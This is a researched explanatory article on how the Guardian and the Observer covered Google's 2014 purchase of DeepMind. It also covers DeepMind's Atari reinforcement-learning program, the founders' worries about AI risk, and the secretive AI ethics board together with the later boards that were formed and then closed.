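# How the Guardian and the Observer covered Google's purchase of DeepMind and its AI ethics board in early 2014

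## What was DeepMind, and why did Google want it?

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 and reportedly agreed, as part of the deal, to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of the technology. The Guardian, a British daily newspaper, reported the purchase. A few weeks later the Observer, its Sunday sister title, ran a long feature by Carole Cadwalladr about Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who had joined Google just over a year earlier.

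Guardian Media Group owned both the Guardian and the Observer in 2014 and published them on one website, so an Observer article from that time is easy to mistake for a Guardian article. The group sold the Observer to Tortoise Media, a London news company, in April 2025.

Hassabis was a chess prodigy and video game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. He met Legg, a New Zealander who worked on the mathematical theory of intelligent machines, at University College London in 2009. Suleyman came from charity and policy work. The three men wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Jonathan Levin, who interviewed Hassabis for the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), recalled the plan as solving intelligence first and then everything else. Few researchers talked this way in 2010. Legg had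 complained in 2008 that the idea of truly intelligent machines was close to taboo among his colleagues, who left it to science fiction.

Investors were scarce for the same reason. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a long feature on the two companies, the name DeepMind first appeared in public on a slide at the Singularity Summit, a conference that the Silicon Valley billionaire Peter Thiel funded. (The singularity is Kurzweil's name for the time when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and changes life in unpredictable ways, which he expects in 2045.) Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted Thiel to invest, which Thiel did. In his talk, Hassabis said that the brain learns by replaying experiences during sleep and that AI researchers should copy it.

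### The Atari program

DeepMind began with games. Hassabis told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that they were "the perfect proving ground" for algorithms. A game supplies a score that a program can read, and losing does no harm. DeepMind's first result that outsiders could inspect came in December 2013. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a program that learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s.

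The program combined deep learning and reinforcement learning. Deep learning means training many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. The network takes in numbers (here, the brightness of each pixel). Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights and passes the results on, and the last layer produces the output. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the output improves. Reinforcement learning means training a program by trial and error, with rewards for good results but no instruction about which move was right.

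Researchers had tried the combination before, with mixed results. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, learned by playing against itself and became better than any person, but the same method did worse at chess, Go and checkers. Theorists then showed that this kind of learning could become unstable when a neural network made the estimates, and most researchers turned to simpler methods.

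In DeepMind's version, an emulator, which is software that imitates the console, drew a screen of 210 by 160 coloured pixels. The program turned the picture grey, shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84, and stacked it with the three pictures before it, because you can't tell which way a ball is moving from one still image. The network took in this stack and produced one number for each move the game allowed, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. Each number, which the researchers call Q, was an estimate of the points still to come if the player made that move now and played well afterwards, with later points counting for less than sooner ones.

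The program usually made the move with the highest Q, but it made some moves at random so that it could find better ones. At the start of training every move was random, and the share fell to one in ten over the first million frames and stayed there. After each move, the program stored what the screen had looked like, what it did, how the score changed and what the screen looked like next. It kept these records for the latest million frames.

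The learning itself came from going back over those records. At each step the program drew 32 of them at random and, for each, compared its old estimate with a better-informed target:

target = r + γ × (highest Q on the next screen)

Here r is the reward that the move earned, and γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that reduces the value of future points. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose a move knocks out a brick for a reward of 1, the network rates the best move on the next screen at 5, and γ is 0.9. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the network had predicted 4, it was 1.5 too low, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the square of that error. Over ten million frames of training, credit for a point spreads back from the move that scored it to the earlier moves that made it possible.

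Drawing the records at random saved data and, by mixing old experience with new, kept the network from getting stuck in a loop. Successive screens look nearly alike, and a network that learns only from the newest ones can come to favour moving left, see mostly the left of the screen, and so learn mostly about that. The technique, called experience replay, sounds much like what Hassabis had told the summit about sleep, although Mnih and colleagues credit it to a 1993 report on robot learning. They had no proof that their method would stay stable, but in practice it did on all seven games.

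Mnih and colleagues reported these average scores. The human figure is an expert's median score after about two hours with each game.

| Game | Random moves | Better of two earlier learning methods | DeepMind's program | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
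| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

The program beat the expert at three games and lost at four. The researchers call its Beam Rider result close to human performance, a generous description of a score that was 55% of the expert's. It scored far below the expert at Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which the researchers say is because these games need strategies that extend over long periods. A rival method, which evolved its players and had help spotting objects on the screen, also beat the program at Space Invaders.

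The program was notable for its method as well as its scores. Earlier programs for these games had relied on features that people designed by hand, whereas this one went directly from raw pixels to joystick moves. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still counts this as a major achievement. DeepMind also used the same design for every game, with one exception. The program normally looked at every fourth frame, but at that rate the blinking lasers in Space Invaders were invisible, so the researchers switched to every third frame for that game. However, DeepMind trained a new network for each game, and what a network learned at Pong was of no use at Breakout. Researchers did not report success across a standard set of 57 Atari games until 2020.

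### Why a games laboratory worried about extinction

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. This was an odd concern for a company whose best program was losing at Space Invaders, but DeepMind's people had brought it with them.

Legg had finished his doctorate in 2008 on superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. He argued in it that there is no reason to take the human brain as the upper limit. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a computer can fill a building. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres a second, and the wires on a chip are about four million times faster. He also took up the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual task, a machine that surpassed people at all such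 tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Legg said only that nobody could rule this out, that the effects would be immense, and that ethical thinking should start early because it has tended to lag behind technology. *machine super intelligence 31st october* (2009), the notice for a talk he gave in London, lists as its last topic whether building such a machine is a good idea.

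Legg kept warning about AI after DeepMind was in business. Answering written questions in June 2011, he called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity within a year or so of reaching that level, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate.

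Legg justified building AGI despite its dangers by arguing that safety research faced a chicken-and-egg problem, since abstract analysis of those dangers would be shaky until somebody had a concrete understanding of how AGI would work. The argument has some merit, but researchers can study and check a design before they build it, and a company that builds AGI in order to understand it also brings the dangerous machine closer. Legg recognized part of this difficulty. He warned that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies and governments might be panicking in secret, and an arms race could follow.

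He also thought AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception and carry its understanding over from one game to another. The Atari program had made a start on learning a range of games this way, but not on carrying its understanding between them.

Jaan Tallinn came to the same worry from outside the field. He is an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, the internet telephone service, and he told Edge that he sold his shares when eBay bought the company in 2005. In a speech on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on existential risk, he recalled finding the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2007 or 2008. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian organisation, and argued that advanced AI would not turn out well by default. After a four-hour meeting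 in 2009, Tallinn decided that the argument was worth taking seriously.

In early 2011 Tallinn saw Hassabis present his research at a conference and started the conversation that led to his investing in DeepMind and joining its board. That May, he said in a phone conversation that the AI developers he had spoken to "aren't necessarily aware of these issues" (edited transcript, Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

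Tallinn's investment got him a hearing at DeepMind but very little control. The online comment *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, evidently written by Tallinn himself, puts his fund's stake at about 1%, from the second and third rounds of investment. He said his general approach was to invest in AI start-ups so that he could hang around in their kitchens and talk about safety to anyone who would listen. At one lunch Hassabis showed him a video of the program winning at Breakout by sending the ball behind the wall of bricks. Tallinn marvelled at it, but he also thought this sudden, unexpected ability was "a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin".

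He said the safety concerns resonated with the DeepMind team. He had a motive to overrate his own influence, but his account fits the other evidence. Legg had won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute for his doctoral work, and Thiel was its largest donor. A founder and two of the investors had therefore all had dealings with the same small organisation, which focused on the danger of superintelligence.

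### Google's shopping list

Google had been collecting AI talent for more than a year. In December 2012 it hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering, to work on machine learning and language. In March 2013 it bought DNNresearch, a start-up founded by the Toronto researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, whose neural network had won a well-known image-recognition contest the previous autumn. It then bought eight robotics companies by mid-December 2013, including Schaft, a Japanese maker of humanoid robots, and Boston Dynamics, famous for walking machines developed with American military money. On 13 January 2014 it announced that it would pay $3.2 billion for Nest Labs, whose thermostat learns when people come and go. The DeepMind news broke less than two weeks later.

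Outsiders could mostly only guess what Google wanted from DeepMind. In *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, published in Fortune, Kopytoff (2014) reported that DeepMind had around 50 employees (other counts were nearer 75) and had yet to sell a product. He suggested that it could improve search results, make advertisements more relevant, tag photographs and sharpen voice recognition. Better learning algorithms might also help Google's digital assistant, Google Now, anticipate more of its users' needs. Nest's appliances would need AI too, as would Google's robots and self-driving cars, though Kopytoff thought it unclear whether DeepMind would have any part in the robots or cars. The analysts he spoke to could not say whether any of this would raise profits, but they saw the purchase as a way of staying ahead of Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook.

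He did not mention extinction but raised similarly everyday dangers, namely face recognition in Google's computerised glasses and an algorithm that wrongly concludes that somebody is seriously ill.

DeepMind had its own reasons to sell, according to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of the company. Thiel had liked the investment in 2010 partly because so few others would have made it, but by late 2012 he found the company too expensive and too mainstream and would invest no more. Hassabis disliked raising money. He was not keen on joining Google either, but his research needed a great deal of computing power, which Google could credibly promise.

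## How did the Guardian report the purchase and the ethics board?

The sale became public on Sunday 26 January 2014, when the American technology news site Re/code reported that Google was buying DeepMind for $400 million. According to Re/code, Google mainly wanted DeepMind's staff, and Google's chief executive, Larry Page, had led the deal himself. Google confirmed the purchase that day but would not discuss the price. In their Reuters story, *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind*, Oreskovic and Roumeliotis (2014) noted that Re/code had not disclosed its source for the figure. They could not immediately reach anyone at DeepMind.

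The Information, a subscription site that covers the technology industry, then reported a price of more than $500 million and said Google had agreed to set up an ethics board, citing two unnamed people familiar with the deal. It said DeepMind had "pushed for" the board, which "will devise rules for how Google can and can't use the technology". A commenter quoted the report's main sentence in *Google may be trying to take over the world*, a discussion on LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky founded.

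On Monday, a Google spokeswoman confirmed the purchase to the French news agency AFP but said "we are not commenting beyond that for now" (*Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, 2014). At that point, only the sale was on the record. Information about the price, the ethics board, its job and DeepMind's part in asking for it all came from sources no outlet named.

### Samuel Gibbs's report

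The Guardian published Samuel Gibbs's report, "Google buys UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind for £400m", on Monday 27 January. In the summary line under the headline, the paper called the deal Google's "biggest EU purchase yet" and described a technology "that aims to make computers think like humans". On 30 January, CBMM (2014), a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had DeepMind as an industrial partner, listed the article in a note congratulating Hassabis.

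Gibbs's standfirst presented "think like humans" only as an aim, which was more careful than the wording in some rival papers. The Daily Telegraph's report, which an Indian newspaper reprinted (Curtis, in *Google snaps up British start-up DeepMind for 400 million pounds*), described technology already "designed to mimic human thought processes". DeepMind's founders did have a very large aim, but "think like humans" doesn't quite describe it, because a machine could do everything that people can do and still work quite differently. DeepMind's Atari program, for example, learned Pong from millions of frames of trial and error.

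Gibbs also asked Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, why Google would want the company. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* repeated his answer. Shanahan said that DeepMind was interested in reinforcement learning and deep learning, and that deep learning is very useful for mining "big data", which Google has a lot of and wants to process. This practical explanation fits what Re/code learned soon afterwards about DeepMind's place inside Google, but it covers only the deep learning half of DeepMind's work. A company that only wanted to sift its existing data would have had less use for reinforcement learning.

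Neither CBMM nor the Monitor shows whether Gibbs mentioned the ethics board or, if he did, whom he credited. The Monitor took Shanahan's comment from the Guardian but credited the news of the board to The Information. Hurn (2017) later wrote in the Guardian, in *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, that nobody confirmed the board when the deal was announced and that the public learned of it only through a leak to The Information. Anything the Guardian printed about the board that Monday therefore probably originated with the two anonymous people behind that leak.

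### Pounds or dollars

The Guardian reported a price of £400 million and Re/code reported $400 million, which makes the Guardian's figure about 65% higher. Smith's TechRadar report, *Google buys AI start-up DeepMind*, converted $400 million to £242 million, a rate of about $1.65 to the pound. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* (2014) used nearly the same rate to convert $500 million to £302 million. At that rate, the Guardian's figure comes to about $660 million, which is also well above The Information's "more than $500 million".

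Two other London papers agreed with the Guardian on the price. Curtis gave it as more than £400 million, and City A.M.'s headline was *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal*. Others kept to the American figures. MoneyWeek's *Google buys British start-up DeepMind Technologies* said around $500 million, and on 5 February Kopytoff still gave a range of $400 million to $500 million in Fortune.

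| Source | Price as reported | At about $1.65 to the pound |
|---|---|---|
| Re/code | $400m | £242m |
| The Information | more than $500m | more than £302m |
| AFP | $400m to $500m | £242m to £302m |
| MoneyWeek | around $500m | around £302m |
| The Guardian | £400m | $660m |
| City A.M. | £400m | $660m |
| Curtis | more than £400m | more than $660m |
| Later accounts | $650m | £393m |

Later figures favour the Guardian's price of £400 million over the $400 million printed by the Christian Science Monitor, which evidently had the Guardian's article to hand. They make it less likely that someone in London typed a pound sign for a dollar sign and that other papers copied the mistake. Later in 2014, 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* gave the price as more than $600 million, and later accounts settled on about $650 million. The figure in Gibbs's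 headline, converted to dollars, was within about 2% of that. The articles that list or quote his report don't show where he got the number, so he could have had a well-placed source or been lucky.

Two universities also gave different prices for DeepMind when they publicised a radio discussion of the deal. Shanahan and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University discussed the purchase on *Today*, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor on BBC Radio to discuss Google's acquistion of "Deep Mind* announced Shanahan's appearance and gave the price as £242 million. The Oxford Martin School's report on Armstrong's appearance gave it as £400 million.

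### Robots, search and a chess prodigy

Little was on the record, so outlets filled out the story in different ways. AFP reported only the confirmation, the price range and a line from DeepMind's one-page website. City A.M., a London business paper, treated the purchase as a local success and profiled Hassabis, covering his teenage chess and early career in games. Unlike most other outlets, it also had a statement from Hassabis, who said that joining Google would "turbo-charge" DeepMind's mission to use machine learning on some of society's toughest problems. Neither AFP nor City A.M. mentioned an ethics board.

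City A.M. was less reliable on the research. It reported that DeepMind had used games "like Pong and Space Invaders" to produce an algorithm that beat humans. The program beat the expert at Pong but lost badly at Space Invaders. DeepMind was founded in 2010, but City A.M. gave the year as 2011, and Reuters and the Telegraph gave it as 2012.

The Christian Science Monitor treated the purchase as a story about robots. It called DeepMind Google's ninth robotics-oriented purchase in a little over a year, although DeepMind made no robots, and mentioned the ethics board only at the end. TechRadar's headline described DeepMind as joining "all of those terrifying robots". The Kurzweil Library, Ray Kurzweil's online collection of press cuttings, lists several similar headlines, including one in which Google had found "an artificial brain to power its robot army" and another in which it was setting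 up the ethics board "to curb the rise of the robots".

The robot stories had some basis, because Google had just bought Boston Dynamics and several other robot makers without explaining why. But nobody had evidence that DeepMind was meant to work with them, and the available evidence pointed to search. Re/code followed up its scoop by reporting that DeepMind would work with Google's search group, known inside the company as Knowledge. City A.M. likewise reported that DeepMind would stay in London and report to Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, under Alan Eustace, who ran the group. Sterling, in *DeepMind Buy Another Google “Moonshot” Of Sorts*, a trade-site summary of Re/code's follow-up, noted that the arrangement was not exclusive and that robots and self-driving cars might benefit too.

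Some writers tried to work out Google's plans from published research. *What does Google want with DeepMind?*, in The Conversation, found solid information "thin on the ground" and looked for clues in Hassabis's three latest papers, all on human brain activity. They dealt with how people take advantage of their habitat, predict what others will do, and remember the past or imagine the future. The article argued that Google's systems could already pick out features in a photograph or a voice, and that DeepMind might add the higher-level thinking that people do with such information. This was a reasonable reading of Hassabis's interests, but it overlooked the Atari paper, which described what his company had built.

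The financial press was less enthusiastic. MoneyWeek's round-up of comment included a warning from the Financial Times that software would take a long time to match the brain. One expert there thought that building something as intelligent as a rat within ten years would be a good result. Paul Murphy of FT Alphaville, the paper's finance blog, doubted that DeepMind could deliver. It had no product, and an earlier games company of Hassabis's had quickly disappeared. MoneyWeek saw signs of a new technology bubble.

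### How one sentence about the board grew

Others repeated The Information's claim in stronger terms. The technology site Ars Technica, in a passage that Afflictor's *An Ethics Board Will Have The Authority* reproduced, wrote that the board would have "the authority to determine" how Google could use AI research, and that DeepMind had "reportedly insisted" on the board before agreeing to a deal. By February, *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?*, from the Center for Journalism Ethics at the University of Wisconsin, had dropped "reportedly" and described the board as a "stipulation" by DeepMind to which Google had agreed. The centre named no source for this.

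One LessWrong commenter argued at the time that "pushed for" suggested only that DeepMind had proposed the board, not that it had refused to sell without one. Another recalled that DeepMind had been considering its own ethics board before the sale, in which case Google may have inherited the idea. DeepMind could still have made the board a condition of the sale, but the quoted sentence did not establish that.

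### What people made of the board

Some AI researchers thought the board was silly. One anonymous researcher told Re/code that it smacked of "the kind of self-aggrandizement that we are so worried about" and that AI was a very long way from raising ethical problems. DeepMind's published results gave no reason to dispute the second claim if the researcher meant machines that could threaten humanity, but it was wrong about AI in general, even in 2014. Lin and Selinger (2014) observed in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* that AI was already used in aircraft, stock markets, surveillance and searches for information. Even a fairly simple program can do harm in any of those uses.

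Patrick Lin, who directed an ethics and technology group at California Polytechnic State University, proposed a modest role for the board. In a comment to Re/code that Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind* reproduced, he said it should "merely raise the potential issues" that software designers might overlook. Such a board would need well-informed members and a company that listens. Making rules for what Google can and can't do would be a much larger role and would also require a way to enforce them, which nobody had reported that Google's board would have.

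Lin and Selinger compared DeepMind to someone who makes sure a buyer knows how to handle a gun responsibly before selling it. The comparison also shows a weakness in DeepMind's position, because the seller of a gun can refuse the sale but has little say over the gun afterwards. In *Huffington Post article on DeepMind-requested AI ethics*, another LessWrong discussion, one commenter doubted that the board could bind Google, given its "army of lawyers", but hoped it might involve the founders, Page and Sergey Brin. *As artificial intelligence grows, so do ethical concerns* (2014), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, described the board as good public relations that could also provide a useful check on engineers, and expressed hope that it would have some sway when privacy and profits conflicted.

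Armstrong was more enthusiastic. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk, and the institute reported that he had "lauded" Google's decision. On the radio, however, most of the dangers he described were more immediate. He said that software that could recognise cats in pictures could also recognise faces, which would make mass surveillance possible, and that computers might take over jobs faster than new ones appeared. He thought logistics, administration and insurance underwriting were especially exposed. Shanahan also called the board "a very good thing" but replied that new technologies had often created jobs as well as destroying them.

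Shanahan's reply does not fully answer Armstrong's worry about speed, because new jobs may eventually come but too late for the people who lost the old ones. But Armstrong's worry is a poor argument for this particular board. A committee at Google could forbid the company to sell face recognition, but it could do very little about unemployment among insurance underwriters if other companies were free to automate their work. Both men also spoke as if Google had decided on the board or already set it up, though Google had not publicly confirmed that it existed.

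A writer on Harvard's blog network welcomed the board for a different reason. *Google & DeepMind*, posted that week, argued that Google was combining robotics and AI more or less behind closed doors, and that society should respond by starting its own legal and ethical debate. James Barrat, who had written a book about the dangers of AI, proposed five policies for the board in the Huffington Post. They included guidelines on when a system may physically harm people, limits on psychological manipulation, and a way to prevent excessive concentrations of power.

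Since neither company would explain why DeepMind wanted a board, reporters went back to written answers Legg had given in a 2011 interview. The Huffington Post quoted his view that human extinction would probably happen eventually and that technology would likely play a part. The New York Times linked to the same interview. The answers were two and a half years old and came from one founder, so they were good evidence of Legg's worries at the time but weaker evidence of what DeepMind had asked Google for. A LessWrong member asked Legg about the board and whether his opinion of the risks had changed, and he replied that they were not doing any media.

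## What was the ethics board, and what became of it?

DeepMind ended its silence about the board later in 2014, when an interviewer quoted by 9to5Google reported that Hassabis was "setting up an ethics board inside Google" to consider the possible downsides of advanced AI. Hassabis said people at Google needed to be aware of these, then laughed and pointed out that DeepMind was still playing Atari games. It took much longer for the public to learn whether DeepMind had insisted on the board and what the board could forbid.

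### Was it a condition of the sale?

In June 2015 Suleyman, by then head of applied AI at DeepMind, spoke at a machine learning event in London. In *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*, a Wall Street Journal report on the talk, Mizroch (2015) wrote that DeepMind had made an ethics and safety board "a condition of its acquisition" and that Google could not allow military or intelligence use of DeepMind's AI work. He did not quote Suleyman on either point or name a source. He may have heard both from Suleyman that day or taken them from earlier press reports. He also got some of the research wrong, writing that the Atari program carried its knowledge from one game to the next. A later article, *Google to talk AI ethics with top minds in the industry*, attributed the condition to Hassabis, but only in paraphrase.

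Mallaby (2026) gives a much fuller account in *The Infinity Machine*. He interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also drew on Suleyman, from whom Hassabis is now estranged. According to Mallaby, Suleyman argued during the sale talks for oversight from outside the company. DeepMind was also talking to Facebook, which had little interest in the idea. DeepMind asked Google to leave it in London, keep its technology out of military use and accept a review board. Don Harrison, who negotiated for Google, objected that this reduced Google's control.

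Harrison had a point, because a buyer normally acquires the right to use a company's inventions as it likes. A board that could refuse a use would have limited that right, but without that power it would have given Suleyman little of what he wanted.

The two sides also disagreed about the price. Harrison valued DeepMind at $10 million for each of its 30 to 40 scientists, or $300 million to $400 million in total. DeepMind wanted about twice as much, and they settled on $650 million. The top of Harrison's range matches the $400 million that Re/code reported in January 2014. Re/code's source may have known about an early valuation and not the final price, though nobody has shown this.

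The founders don't seem to have accepted a lower price from Google in exchange for the board, because the final figure was much closer to their demand than to Harrison's valuation. But they did turn down a higher offer from Facebook, according to the *Book review* of Mallaby's history.

Hassabis had reasons other than oversight for turning down Facebook's money. He rejected Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, because Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly for its computing power. DeepMind also turned down Elon Musk, one of its investors, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket maker SpaceX. Musk had tried to buy the company, saying he wanted to keep AI safe.

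There is good evidence that the founders demanded a board and that Google agreed to one in order to get the company, so the board was a condition of the sale in the ordinary sense. It is less clear that all three founders would have refused to sell without it. Suleyman pressed hardest for the board, while Hassabis, whose decision counted most, cared a great deal about computers.

### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

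In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* that the board was backed by a contract. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* quoted the main passages. Google and DeepMind signed the contract, which Hodson called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, in the year before the acquisition. It prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind created. An unnamed person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep its most valuable and potentially most dangerous technology. The board's membership was still secret, though all three DeepMind founders were rumoured to be on it.

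Hodson and Mallaby both describe a board that DeepMind negotiated before it was sold. Harrison's complaint about lost control makes more sense if the board was meant to have real powers. A signed contract would also explain why reporters in 2014 heard that the board would make rules for Google, not only advise it.

The accounts differ on how much DeepMind had won. Mallaby and others report that its leaders spent the following years asking for more independence, which they had less reason to do if the agreement had already given DeepMind firm control over AGI. The accounts could be reconciled if the agreement covered only AGI, which DeepMind had not built, and left Google in charge of everything else, including DeepMind's existing programs. Futurism noted that some of Hodson's anonymous sources doubted DeepMind would ever reach AGI.

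A clause like this would be hard to use even after a breakthrough. Somebody would have to decide that a particular program counted as AGI, and Google would have a strong incentive to say it did not. DeepMind also depended on Google for its computers and budget, so a legal right to control the program would be much less useful because DeepMind could not afford to run it alone.

Keeping AGI out of Google's control is also different from having outsiders oversee it. If the rumour about the founders was right, the people building AGI would have helped decide what to do with it. That would have protected against recklessness at Google but not at DeepMind, and Suleyman's argument for outside oversight applied to both companies.

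### The meeting at SpaceX

The only board meeting anyone has described in public took place at SpaceX. According to an extract in TIME from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, Musk had tried to stop the sale to Google, telling Hassabis that the future of AI "should not be controlled by Larry", meaning Larry Page. After that failed, Page agreed to create a "safety council" with Musk as a member. Page, Hassabis and Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, attended its first and only meeting, along with Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and a few others. Musk decided the council was worthless.

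Mallaby also describes the meeting as fruitless and dates it to August 2015, which does not fit Isaacson's order of events. In the extract, Musk reacts to the meeting by holding dinners about how to counter Google and by taking his worries to President Obama, whom he met in May 2015. If Mallaby has the date right, Musk was already looking for ways to counter Google when he attended a meeting to help oversee its AI laboratory.

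Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, a rival laboratory, that December. The *Book review* quotes Mallaby on how angry this made Hassabis. He had trusted Musk and Hoffman enough to invite them, and he felt that they had learned about his company's plans and used that knowledge against him. Hassabis had hoped that the best AI researchers would work as a single team, sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project, and inviting powerful outsiders made sense if they were going to join it.

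This is Hassabis's side of the story, and Musk already opposed Google before the sale, so he may have wanted a competitor even without hearing DeepMind's plans. But the board's members were plainly chosen badly, since Musk had recently lost a bid for the company he was supposed to help oversee and had the money to start another.

The council at SpaceX may not have been quite the same body as the board in Hodson's contract. The *Book review* treats the gathering as a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, while Isaacson describes a council that Page promised after the sale. The membership could also have changed between the meeting and the 2019 rumours.

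### Who was on it?

Google was already refusing to name the board's members in June 2015. At a London event that month, Suleyman would not discuss who they were, how Google chose them, how the board would work or what powers it would have. "We will make it public in due course," he told Mizroch. Asked why Google kept the membership secret, he replied, "That's what I said to Larry", and said that he completely agreed. He added that "fundamentally we remain a corporation". A Google spokeswoman also declined to comment. If Mallaby's date for the SpaceX meeting is right, the board had not yet met.

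Mizroch pointed out that Google could be open about such panels when it wanted to. In 2014 it had set up one on Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove some results about them. Google published the members' names and held the panel's meetings in public, though Schmidt and Google's chief legal officer led it. On AI ethics, Suleyman said Google was assembling academics, lawyers, economists and philosophers, but only three or four people were working on the subject so far.

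His remarks that day also suggest he wanted the board to do a different job than Legg or Tallinn would have wanted. He called existential risk "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" and compared AI to washing machines and tractors, which people build, control and limit. Only four years earlier, Legg had called AI his number one risk for the century. A board that answered to both founders would have had to decide whether its job was to prevent extinction or to deal with more immediate harms.

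By December 2016, Suleyman was saying that the board would focus on fully general learning systems and that the risks it was meant to address were decades away. Nature World News (2016) reported that he said this when asked about the board again at a technology conference. He had earlier hoped to publish the members' names. His answer made the secrecy seem a less urgent problem, but it also left the board with nothing to review for decades.

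In 2017, three years after Gibbs's report, Alex Hern asked in the Guardian what had happened to the board. There was still no public answer in March 2019, when Google announced a different advisory council. Shead (2019) wrote in the Forbes article *Google Announced An AI Advisory Council* that the board from the DeepMind deal "remains shrouded in mystery".

### Boards with names

DeepMind did publish the names of reviewers on a different panel. When it launched a health business in February 2016, it announced an independent panel to examine that work, including projects with Britain's National Health Service. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) listed all nine members in its annual report, among them Richard Horton, the editor of The Lancet. DeepMind's health work moved to Google, and in April 2019 Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health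 AI* cited a Wall Street Journal report that Google was shutting the panel down.

In October 2017 DeepMind also started an "ethics and society" unit to study how new technologies affect society (*Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence*, 2017). This research role did not in itself give the unit the power to stop a use of AI that it thought was wrong.

The Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which Google announced in March 2019, did even worse than the health panel. It was to have eight members from outside Google and meet four times that year. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, it lasted barely more than a week. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her comments about transgender people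 and her organisation's scepticism about climate change. The choice of a drone company's chief executive was also controversial.

One of the eight, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, regretted the loss. Bryson (2019) explained in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that the council was due to spend its whole first meeting testing a face recognition policy that Google had drafted. Face recognition was one of the dangers Armstrong had raised on the radio in 2014. Five years later, Google cancelled the council before its outside members could examine the policy.

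The health panel worked for three years with its members' names public from the start, although a defender of secrecy could point out that publishing the names brought this council down. Google could close either body whenever it liked.

Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* gives an example of a stronger arrangement, Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. But a company gives up much less by letting outsiders rule on a post than by letting them rule on its most valuable technology.

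### Three, three and three

DeepMind's leaders wanted an arrangement that Google could not simply shut down. Mallaby describes a plan for a board with three members from DeepMind, three independent members and three from Alphabet, which became Google's parent company in 2015.

If each member had one vote and a simple majority decided, five votes would win, so DeepMind and Alphabet would each need the support of two of the three independents. The independents would therefore settle any dispute between the two companies, and it would matter a great deal who appointed them and whether anyone could remove them.

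Alphabet had an obvious reason to dislike this plan, since it was paying for the research but could lose by six votes to three on the most important questions. Harrison had made much the same objection before the sale. The public could also reasonably object that nobody would have elected the three independents either. Still, they would have been a check on two companies that otherwise answered only to each other.

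The plan failed in April 2021, when Google ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more independence, according to Audioboom's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* (2021), the notes to a Wall Street Journal podcast. Hassabis told his staff on a video call. Fudzilla's *Google calls off DeepMind talks* reported that he told them an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

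The Verge identified this body as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board, and noted that the Journal's report did not explain what had happened to the original board. DeepMind told The Verge that it still had "operational autonomy". Suleyman, who had argued for outside oversight in the sale talks, got a seat on the council, but he had moved to Google by then.

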